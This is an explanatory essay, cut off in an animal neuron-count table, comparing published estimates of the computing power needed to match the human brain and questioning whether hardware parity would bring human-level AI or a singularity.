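# How much hardware it takes to match animal and human cognition, and whether reaching it would be a singularity

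## The question and the units it is measured in

Researchers compare computers with brains by estimating how much computing hardware it would take to do the work of a given nervous system, from a worm's few hundred neurons to the tens of billions in a human head. The mathematician John von Neumann published an estimate for the human brain as early as 1958. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later combined such estimates with projections of computing power to forecast the year in which an available machine would equal a human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, collected these estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and added his own.

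Popular accounts of such forecasts tend to run three claims together:

- A machine has the estimated computing capacity of a given brain. This is hardware parity.
- A machine with that capacity will think as well as the brain's owner. For a human brain, that means human-level AI: a system that performs the full range of cognitive tasks about as well as people do.
- Human-level machines would bring a technological singularity, a disputed name for a break in history caused by machine intelligence.

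Suppose a company builds a computer whose speed and memory match even a generous estimate for one human brain. The computer has hardware parity, but it can't do any mental work because nobody has written or trained a program to run on it. Years later, engineers load a program that can do any mental work an ordinary adult can, at the same pace, but running it costs a thousand times an adult's wage. The computer now matches human cognition, but it adds only as much labor as one very expensive worker. A singularity would take something more, such as cheap copies, much higher speed, or machines that design better machines.

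The roundworm *C. elegans* already shows a gap between computing capacity and performance. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce nervous systems in computers, the arithmetic for simulating the worm is within reach of a modern graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that also runs most AI. Yet the digital worms built so far have a limited and often inaccurate range of behaviour, according to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025). Faster chips would not fix this, because modellers mostly lack data on how each cell and connection behaves, which the wiring map does not supply.

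Moravec and Kurzweil knew that hardware needs software, and each made a separate argument that the software would come. Moravec thought computer power set the pace of progress. Machine learning gives his view some support, since training turns computation and data into programs that nobody knows how to write by hand. But training a program takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about ten billion operations to classify a picture and took about a billion times as many to train. A machine just big enough to run a human-level program could therefore be far too small to produce one.

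Even "the capacity of a brain" is ambiguous. It might mean the number of operations needed to do the same tasks by any method, the number needed to do them in a brain-like way, the number at which engineers could realistically find a working system, or some looser analogy with the ratings of ordinary computers. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. You can work out a number of bricks that would certainly be enough, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". Carlsmith therefore settles for an amount of computing that is enough, given the right software. This is not a minimum, so a cleverer method might reach human performance on less hardware than parity suggests.

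### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect input from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries output away. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to its terminals, where it can release chemicals (neurotransmitters) into a very thin gap. Receptors on the next neuron pick them up and shift that neuron's voltage. The junction where this happens is called a synapse.

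Modellers often describe a synapse with a single number, its weight, which measures how strongly an arriving spike pushes the next cell toward or away from firing. Weights change with the recent activity of the two cells, and neuroscientists think the longer-lasting changes underlie learning and memory.

Much happens in the brain that this basic story leaves out. Carlsmith's list includes chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and alter whole groups of neurons, direct electrical junctions between cells, the electric fields of neighbouring neurons, and glia, the non-neuronal cells that biologists long thought did only maintenance. Nobody knows how much of this a computer would have to reproduce, which is one reason published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many powers of ten.

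### The human brain in figures

The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues break this down into about 69 billion in the cerebellum (only a tenth of the brain's volume), about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, and fewer than one billion elsewhere. That most of the neurons are in the cerebellum is a reason to be cautious about treating the total as a measure of intelligence.

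Estimates of the number of neurons in the human brain rest on very few brains. *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016) recounts that for half a century the accepted figure was 100 billion neurons, plus a trillion glial cells. In 2009 a new technique, which turns brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts samples of it, lowered the neuron figure to 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that this figure came from four male brains, with counts from about 79 to 95 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. The one other whole-brain study he could find used the same technique on five elderly women and averaged 67 billion, with an interval of roughly 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made that lower count, defended the standard figure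 against criticisms of sample size and method in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). Goriely seems right that nine brains are too few to settle the matter, but an error of a quarter hardly affects comparisons with computers, because the other uncertainties are much larger.

The number of synapses is one of those uncertainties. Estimates for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise count, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the outer sheet that makes up most of the cerebral cortex. Dividing the whole-brain estimates by 86 billion neurons gives about 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. In human recordings, which mostly come from patients, neurons often average 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at rest, and some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 or more during a task.

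The human brain runs on about 20 watts; *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25.

### Why arithmetic is not enough

Every synaptic weight must be stored and be available where the arithmetic happens. In a brain, the synapse both stores the weight and applies it. A conventional computer stores the weights in memory and fetches them to a processor. In a large machine, that memory may belong to another processor across the room.

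With fairly simple neuron models, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time takes around 10<sup>14</sup> arithmetic operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top-end GPU can do the arithmetic but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. At human scale, storing just one 32-bit number for each of 100 trillion synapses would fill the memory of about 1,400 such GPUs. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its weights, so he had his program regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step instead.

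Moving data is often a tighter limit than storing it. Peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed at which they exchange data with each other by 1.4. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the arithmetic speed of Japan's 2004 Earth Simulator but only 540 times the memory. A forecast based on arithmetic speed alone will therefore tend to predict parity too early.

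### The units

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS | Millions of processor instructions per second, the older measure that Moravec used | How much work each instruction does, which varies with the processor; memory; data movement |
| FLOP/s | Floating-point operations per second: additions, multiplications and the like on numbers in a form of scientific notation | Memory; data movement; the precision of the numbers; how much of its peak speed a machine reaches on a real program |
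| Neuron count | Cells, or the units that stand in for them | Connections per neuron; how complex each neuron is; how active it is |
| Synapse count | Connections between neurons | How often spikes use them; whether they learn; whether the wiring resembles a real brain's |
| Synaptic events per second | Spikes arriving at synapses, or synapses multiplied by average firing rate | What each event costs to compute; signalling that does not use spikes |
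| Real-time factor | Computing time divided by simulated time | How detailed the model is, and whether its activity is right |

FLOP measures a total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many are done per second. Training compute is usually given as a total and brain estimates as a rate, and people who compare them carelessly mix up the two.

Synaptic events per second come closest to measuring what a brain is doing at a given moment, but estimates of them depend on uncertain synapse counts and firing rates. A hundred trillion synapses at one spike per second produce 10<sup>14</sup> events per second, while a thousand trillion at ten spikes per second produce 10<sup>16</sup>. This hundredfold range does not include the uncertainty about how many FLOP each event is worth.

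The FLOP/s needed to run the same brain model can also vary widely depending on how the code is written. Most simulations move forward in fixed steps, typically of a tenth of a millisecond, and update every synapse at every step. Each synapse is therefore updated 10,000 times per second, though it may carry only one spike in that time. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this can cut the computing load by a few orders of magnitude, though the saving shrinks in dense networks where many neurons fire at high rates.

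Neuron and synapse counts can also give very different estimates of how close a machine is to a human brain. Intel's Hala Point is a neuromorphic computer, with circuits designed to run networks of spiking units and memory placed next to processing. It has 1.15 billion neurons, about 1.3% as many as a human brain, and 128 billion synapses, at most 0.13% as many. Press coverage of such machines is likely to lead with the larger percentage.

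The real-time factor is the easiest unit to grasp. It is the number of seconds a computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity. The largest human-scale run that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the Digital Twin Brain, had a factor between 65 and 119, depending on how fast its neurons fired. At a factor of 119, one second of brain activity took about two minutes on about 14,000 GPUs. Schons attributes the delay to the connections between the GPUs.

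### Three different things called neurons

A unit in a deep network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce a number. The standard design has no spikes and no voltage that builds up and leaks away over time. Schons writes that these "neural networks" have very little in common with brain tissue.

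Neurons in neuromorphic chips usually spike, but typically by a very simple rule. In the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, one voltage rises with input, leaks back towards rest, and resets after crossing a threshold. This takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond on an ordinary processor. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Both models treat the neuron as a single point, but dendrites can do some processing of their own, so more detailed models divide the cell into compartments, sometimes thousands, each with its own voltage.

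A living neuron has all this plus dozens of types of ion channel, changing synapses and a chemical environment that alters its behaviour. We don't know how much of that matters for thinking, and a simple formula may capture most of what does. But the claim that a chip contains a million neurons means only that it can run a million copies of the formula it uses for a neuron.

### Simulation and emulation

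Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, whether or not it produces them in the same way. An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces their internal causes, at some stated level of detail.

Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if you ask it about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. More training on the diary would not fix this, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

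They also set minimum requirements for a brain emulation: a verified wiring diagram, diverse cell types, neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signalling systems, and very fine time resolution. A model could meet all of these and still be inaccurate, because they cover what it contains and not how well it predicts. Human-level AI does not require emulating a brain, so the failure to build a faithful digital worm is weak evidence against reaching it by other routes. The failure is much stronger evidence against the idea that enough hardware plus a wiring diagram produces a mind.

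Large brain models often fall between the two terms. The Digital Twin Brain has as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, but it represents each one as a single point. Its makers set the connection probabilities from brain scans because nobody has traced the wiring of a human brain.

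## Estimates of the computing power of the human brain

Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP/s, according to *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a compilation by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts. Much of that spread exists because the estimates are for different things. Some are for a machine that does the brain's work by any efficient method, others for one that reproduces its electrical signals, and a few for one that reproduces its chemistry.

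Carlsmith sorts the estimates into four methods. The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up from there. The mechanistic method counts the brain's signalling events and assigns each a number of operations. The limit method calculates how much computation the brain's energy supply could support. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information.

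### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and robot-vision programs already did a similar job.

About a million nerve fibres leave the retina for the brain. Moravec took each fibre to report on one patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there, and he judged that the retina gets through about ten of these million-point images a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina's work comes to:

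1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

He estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times the size of the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, for the whole brain.

The factor of 100,000 is uncertain. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, about 1/30,000 of the brain's, so a factor of 100,000 requires the retina to cover only about a third of a square centimetre. Scaling by neurons changes the answer much more. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which implies that the brain would need 10<sup>12</sup> instructions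 per second. His scaling by volume allots 1,000 instructions per second to the average brain neuron and only ten to the average retinal neuron. That might be right, perhaps because neurons elsewhere have more connections, but the calculation doesn't show that it is.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary of his longer study, considered scaling from the retina to the whole brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use. The scaling factors range from 1,000 to a million, so the same retina figure gives whole-brain estimates from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>.

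The retina may also not be representative of the brain. Carlsmith points out that it is more specialised than most brain tissue, changes less with experience, and works under unusual physical constraints, such as having to let light through. Because it learns little, it is a poor guide to how much computation learning requires.

Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that something expected failed to appear, and adjust to different levels of light. Researchers have trained deep networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells, and Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure for the same tissue. Scaling this estimate up to the whole brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith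 puts little weight on these numbers, because they depend heavily on the size of the image and on how the models would scale to a million cells, and because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large. Still, when estimates for one of the best-understood pieces of neural tissue differ this much, it is hard to have much confidence in a whole-brain figure based on any one of them.

Moravec's figure was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He said it did not cover a neuron-by-neuron simulation. A real neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second, and he thought 1,000 instructions were probably too few to simulate that.

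### The Deep Blue check

Moravec tested his estimate against chess. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to Moravec, its special-purpose chips processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The two players were close in strength, so the match is consistent with his estimate if Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which Moravec found plausible.

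But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the retina calculation had come out at 10 billion MIPS instead, an efficiency of about one in 3,000 would have reconciled it with the match, and it's hard to see what would have ruled that out. A chess program that found equally good moves with fewer calculations would also have changed the fraction. So the match gives the estimate very little support.

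The estimate depends heavily on the choice of task. In the same paper, Moravec rates people's general-purpose calculating ability, the kind used to work through a computer's instructions by hand, at less than a millionth of a MIPS. Scaling up from arithmetic instead of vision would give the brain less computing power than a pocket calculator. Vision gives a high figure because people are good at it and computers in 1998 were not.

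Moravec also noticed that if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate of its computing power, about the same ratio that computers have had for most of their history. But the figure of one byte per synapse was a guess, and he said computers keep to that ratio because customers choose machines that have it.

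### Other regions of the brain

Kurzweil made comparisons of the same kind, two of which, from 2005, Carlsmith quotes. Kurzweil estimated 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second for the whole brain from computer models of how the auditory system locates sounds. He also used a simulation of part of the cerebellum that took about 10<sup>8</sup> calculations per second for 10,000 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron, which gives 10<sup>15</sup> for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the future of AI, compared networks for vision, speech recognition and translation with the parts of the brain that do similar work. He concluded that a machine with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

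The visual cortex is a harder case, and it shows that these comparisons are incomplete. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10<sup>9</sup> operations to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so Carlsmith reckons that running the network at human pace takes about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. He estimates that the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons. Scaling up by neuron count would then give 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is a thousand times less than Drexler's figure if the share is 1%, and ten thousand times less if it is 10%.

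That figure is probably much too low. The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning. The networks available in 2020 sorted pictures into only a thousand categories, usually worked from smaller images than the visual cortex receives, and failed on altered pictures that would not fool a person. Correcting for these differences raises the figure, but nobody knows by how much. Carlsmith takes the exercise as weak evidence that his own range, based on counting spikes, isn't much too low.

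Every functional estimate can be too low, because the tissue may do more than the program, or too high, because the program may be wasteful. We can't tell which error is larger without knowing what the tissue does, and neuroscientists mostly don't know that outside the senses and the control of movement.

### Counting synapses and spikes

Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that the brain performs about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 1,000 connections each and assumed that each connection could operate 200 times a second, which gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> before rounding. He also gave 10<sup>19</sup> as an upper bound for simulating an individual's personality, allowing 1,000 calculations each time a connection operates to account for the way inputs interact in the dendrites.

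Kurzweil's figure of 200 per second for each connection is the weak point of his estimate. It describes how often a connection could work, but the average neuron fires only about once a second. Using one spike per second with his count of connections gives 10<sup>14</sup> per second.

Carlsmith builds his mechanistic estimate on spikes that actually arrive. His reasoning is that whatever goes on inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that gets the signals right can therefore skip or summarise the rest. He budgets separately for the effect of each spike at a synapse and for each neuron's "decision" whether to fire:

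| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for synapses** | **10<sup>13</sup>** | **10<sup>17</sup>** |
| Neurons | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| **FLOP/s for firing decisions** | **10<sup>13</sup>** | **10<sup>17</sup>** |

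Adding the two budgets doubles each end, which makes no difference at this level of precision.

The firing rates are lower than most earlier authors used and many recordings suggest. Carlsmith distrusts the recordings because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that researchers may overlook them. He relies more on calculations of the energy that spikes use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or 0.94 if the energy used per spike is deliberately underestimated. At an average of 1.8, the spikes would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. If Lennie was badly wrong and the true average is ten, the top of the range rises to 10<sup>18</sup>.

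In the simplest model, a spike through a synapse takes one FLOP, because it just adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the next neuron. The addition doesn't need to be very precise. Estimates of how many distinct strengths a synapse can have start at two, and one careful study found at least 26. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, which can take billions of values, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough.

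The allowance of up to 100 FLOP leaves room for details that this model ignores. A real synapse responds to an arriving spike with a probability that can be below 10% or above 90%, and its effect on the next neuron rises and fades over milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for that rise and fall. His total for the brain, which he meant as a lower bound, is 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s and also covers learning and firing decisions. Two experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a program could summarise the rise and fall fairly easily or leave it out. Another thought it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness of its synapses in some complicated way.

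The high end of Carlsmith's estimate for firing decisions is enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, with each neuron treated as a single point. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that more detail than necessary. He does not budget separately for learning. Some learning processes work on slower timescales than spiking, so they may need less compute per second, though he calls this a significant source of uncertainty. He also makes no separate allowance for diffusing chemicals, glia or electric fields. Because these are slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to performance than spikes, they could add little to the total even if they are essential to thought.

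Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are the judgments of one philosopher, who spoke to more than 30 experts and warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

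Many other authors have done the same kind of multiplication, and Carlsmith found results from about 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. Near the low end, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas assumed 10<sup>10</sup> neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times a second, and divided the resulting 10<sup>14</sup> bits per second into 64-bit words. Near the high end, Bostrom in 1998 assumed 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 5,000 synapses each, firing 100 times a second and carrying five bits per signal. These estimates don't confirm one another, because they all count spikes and would all be wrong if that approach is wrong. They differ mainly in their assumed synapse counts and firing rates.

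### What emulation would cost

All these authors were mostly asking what it takes to match the brain's performance. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom asked what it would take to emulate a brain in real time, and their answer depends on the level of detail. AI Impacts lists their figures for the three levels that participants in a workshop on brain emulation thought most plausible:

- 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s for a spiking neural network, which includes every neuron's firing and the state of its synapses
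- 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s for electrophysiology, which adds the flow of ions through the membranes
- 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of small molecules inside the cells

The full list runs from 10<sup>15</sup>, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10<sup>43</sup>, for the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith considers the numbers very rough, and he thinks the 10<sup>18</sup> estimate is inconsistent with the roadmap's own method. It assumes 10<sup>15</sup> components, ten operations for each, and 1,000 time steps a second, which makes 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. This tenfold discrepancy matters far less than the choice of level, which can change the estimate by up to 28 powers of ten. The only basis the roadmap had for choosing a level was an informal poll of attendees at a workshop on brain emulation.

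Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two more specific scenarios in 2025. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The more complex one uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons divided into five compartments, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with repeated use. For a simulation at human scale, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the same work, give a requirement of around 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The data behind the more complex scenario show where that comes from:

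- Synapses: 170 trillion × 8 operations × 10,000 time steps per second ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s
- Neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million operations per second ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

Synapses account for 98% of the total computation. If the rest rises in proportion to the number of dendritic compartments per neuron, modeling each neuron with 500 compartments instead of five would only triple the total.

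Emulating a brain could take more computing power than either scenario estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues left out glia, diffusing chemicals and lasting changes in synapses, so a brain emulated this way could not form new memories. They also counted only the operations in the model's equations, not the time a machine spends moving data.

### Time steps against spikes

Most of the 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s is used to update synapses when no spike is arriving. The scenario above updates each synapse 10,000 times per second, with 8 operations per update, so each synapse requires 80,000 operations per second however rarely spikes arrive.

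An event-driven program does more work per spike, because it has to calculate all at once how far the synapse has recovered since the last spike. If that takes 100 operations and the average neuron fires once a second, each synapse needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000. This reduces the total for all 170 trillion synapses by a factor of 800, from 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s to 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

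The computation needed for the whole brain falls by a smaller factor, about 40. The voltage in a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron changes continuously, so the program has to keep computing it between spikes, and the neurons still need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a reduction of several orders of magnitude for this scenario, but on these figures that holds only for the synapses.

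This difference in counting explains much of the gap between the 2025 figure and Carlsmith's. Carlsmith notes that even with longer steps of one millisecond, a program that updates every synapse at every step must make 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> updates a second. He estimates that only 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes arrive each second. He sees the wasted updates as an engineering problem, not something the brain's work requires.

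### How much work one neuron does

The most detailed neuron model in the estimates so far needs a few million operations per second. The neuroscientists David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London argued that a single cortical neuron is much more complicated than the units in AI systems. They trained artificial neural networks to produce the same output spikes as a detailed computer model of one such neuron when given the same input spikes. Doing this well required a network with several layers.

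They attributed much of the difficulty to NMDA receptors, which are found at many synapses. The channels these receptors control respond to the local voltage as well as to the arriving chemical, and have a long-lasting effect. The effect of one input therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring inputs, which a single weight per synapse can't capture.

Carlsmith calculates that the model could imply about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain if every neuron needs its own deep network. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, this is 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s each, which is 10,000 times the most he allows for a neuron and about 3,000 times the computation needed for the five-compartment neuron above.

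The 10<sup>21</sup> figure should not be read as a requirement, because the experiment measured how large a certain kind of network must be to copy a neuron, which may be far more than the least computation that would do the same job. Deep networks are general-purpose tools and can need a great many multiplications to imitate something that a short set of equations describes. Here the equations already existed, since the network was copying a computer model of a neuron.

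The other reason is that matching the brain's performance may not require matching its neurons. Carlsmith points to noise and redundancy among neurons, and to signs that large groups of them vary together in fairly simple ways. If the brain uses many unreliable cells to do one reliable job, a program can do the job directly, as Moravec assumed. Rating a computer chip by the computation needed to simulate its smallest parts would credit it with far more FLOP/s than it can deliver, because a single FLOP consists of a long series of simpler logic operations. Estimates based on simulating neurons could overstate the brain's computing power in the same way.

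The complexity of dendrites may still matter. Neuroscientists can't yet record all the inputs to a neuron in a behaving animal, so they can't check which details affect its output in practice. Some of the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to start from simple models that had had some success and ask for evidence that anything more was necessary, while others started from the full complexity and asked for evidence that a simplification would lose nothing. Stephen Larson, who works on a digital *C. elegans*, was one of the latter and favoured planning around the most conservative estimates.

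Larson's caution seems right for emulation, because an emulation has to copy the behaviour of the neurons. If the goal is to match the brain's performance, a neuron that takes a lot of computation to simulate matters only if no program can do the same work with less. Experiments on one neuron at a time can't settle whether such a program exists.

### What 20 watts can pay for

Physics sets a minimum price for erasing information. When a computer resets a bit that might have been 0 or 1, two possible states become one, and the lost information has to leave as heat. Landauer's principle, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, gives the least energy this can take as *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin:

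1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> J/K × 310 K × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit

The brain uses about 20 joules per second, so:

20 ÷ (3.0 × 10<sup>−21</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures per second

Sandberg published a figure of 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> in 2016. It is higher because, as the passage Carlsmith quotes shows, Sandberg divided by 1.3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, less than half the value the formula gives at body temperature.

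The result is a ceiling because it assumes that the brain uses all its energy to erase bits, at the theoretical minimum energy per bit. Real synapses and cells use far more, 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the thermodynamic minimum according to one 1998 estimate. Dividing the ceiling by those factors leaves roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> bits per second. That is close to Carlsmith's range, though the agreement is partly luck, since bits and FLOPs are different units.

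The ceiling is another reason to doubt that a brain does 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. If each operation corresponded to erasing at least one bit, the brain's energy use would be within a factor of seven of the theoretical minimum, whereas the 1998 estimate puts it at least 100,000 times above. The deep network probably does much more arithmetic than the neuron it copies.

The argument has gaps. Landauer's principle applies only to operations that destroy information, and in theory a system can compute without doing so. More importantly, a computer may need many operations to imitate one physical event. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating every molecule in a human brain in real time would take 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP/s. This can be far above the ceiling without breaking any law of physics, because it measures the computation needed to imitate the chemistry,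 not the computation the chemistry performs. A limit on FLOP/s based on the brain's energy use therefore assumes that a well-designed program needs no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain's performance takes more than the limit method suggests, and several of his experts were quite confident of this, but he doesn't consider the method conclusive.

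### Comparing communication

AI Impacts compared brains with supercomputers by how much information they move. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how many links in a large network a computer can follow in a second. It estimated that the human brain performs between 0.18 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. Eight supercomputers performed about 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic, it performs the equivalent of about 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

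AI Impacts' range for the brain's TEPS is exactly the product of its estimates of synapses (180 to 320 trillion) and firing rates (0.1 to 2 spikes per second), so it isn't independent support for the higher spike-based figures. The method adds only the supercomputers' ratio of about 500 FLOP for each link. In effect, it counts spikes and assigns 500 FLOP to each, where Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. There is no obvious reason why the brain should share that ratio with machines built for scientific calculation, and AI Impacts says that it has not looked into how similar the two are.

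### The estimates by what they would match

The estimates below assume suitable software, and all but the last row describe a rate at which a machine would run.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What a machine at this rate would match |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> instructions | Human behaviour, using very efficient programs |
| Drexler, from AI systems | Less than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | The brain's basic functional capacity |
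| Carlsmith, from spikes | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> FLOP; 10<sup>15</sup> more likely than not enough | Human performance on cognitive tasks |
| Kurzweil, from connections | 10<sup>16</sup> calculations | Every connection working 200 times a second |
| AI Impacts, from communication | 10<sup>16</sup>–3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP | The brain's signal traffic, with a supercomputer's ratio of arithmetic to communication |
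| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | The firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, five-compartment neurons | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP with fixed time steps; about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> if synapses update only on spikes | Electrical activity in some detail, without lasting memory |
| Kurzweil, upper bound | 10<sup>19</sup> calculations | An individual's personality |
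| Beniaguev, Segev and London's network, scaled up by Carlsmith | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | The input and output of every neuron, each copied by a deep network |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | The flow of ions through every neuron's membrane |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The chemistry inside the cells as well |
| Landauer bound at 20 watts | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures | Nothing in particular; it is a ceiling on the information a brain can erase |

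## The gap between animal brains and the human brain

The simplest way to turn an estimate for the human brain into one for a mouse or a monkey is to scale it by the number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give neuron counts for the worm, fly, mouse and human. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the elephant's neurons in *The elephant brain in numbers*. The totals for the cat, macaque and chimpanzee are rougher because they come from compiled lists that mix full counts with estimates from brain mass.

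| Animal | Neurons | Human total divided by animal's | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About 300 | 285 million | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 610,000 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
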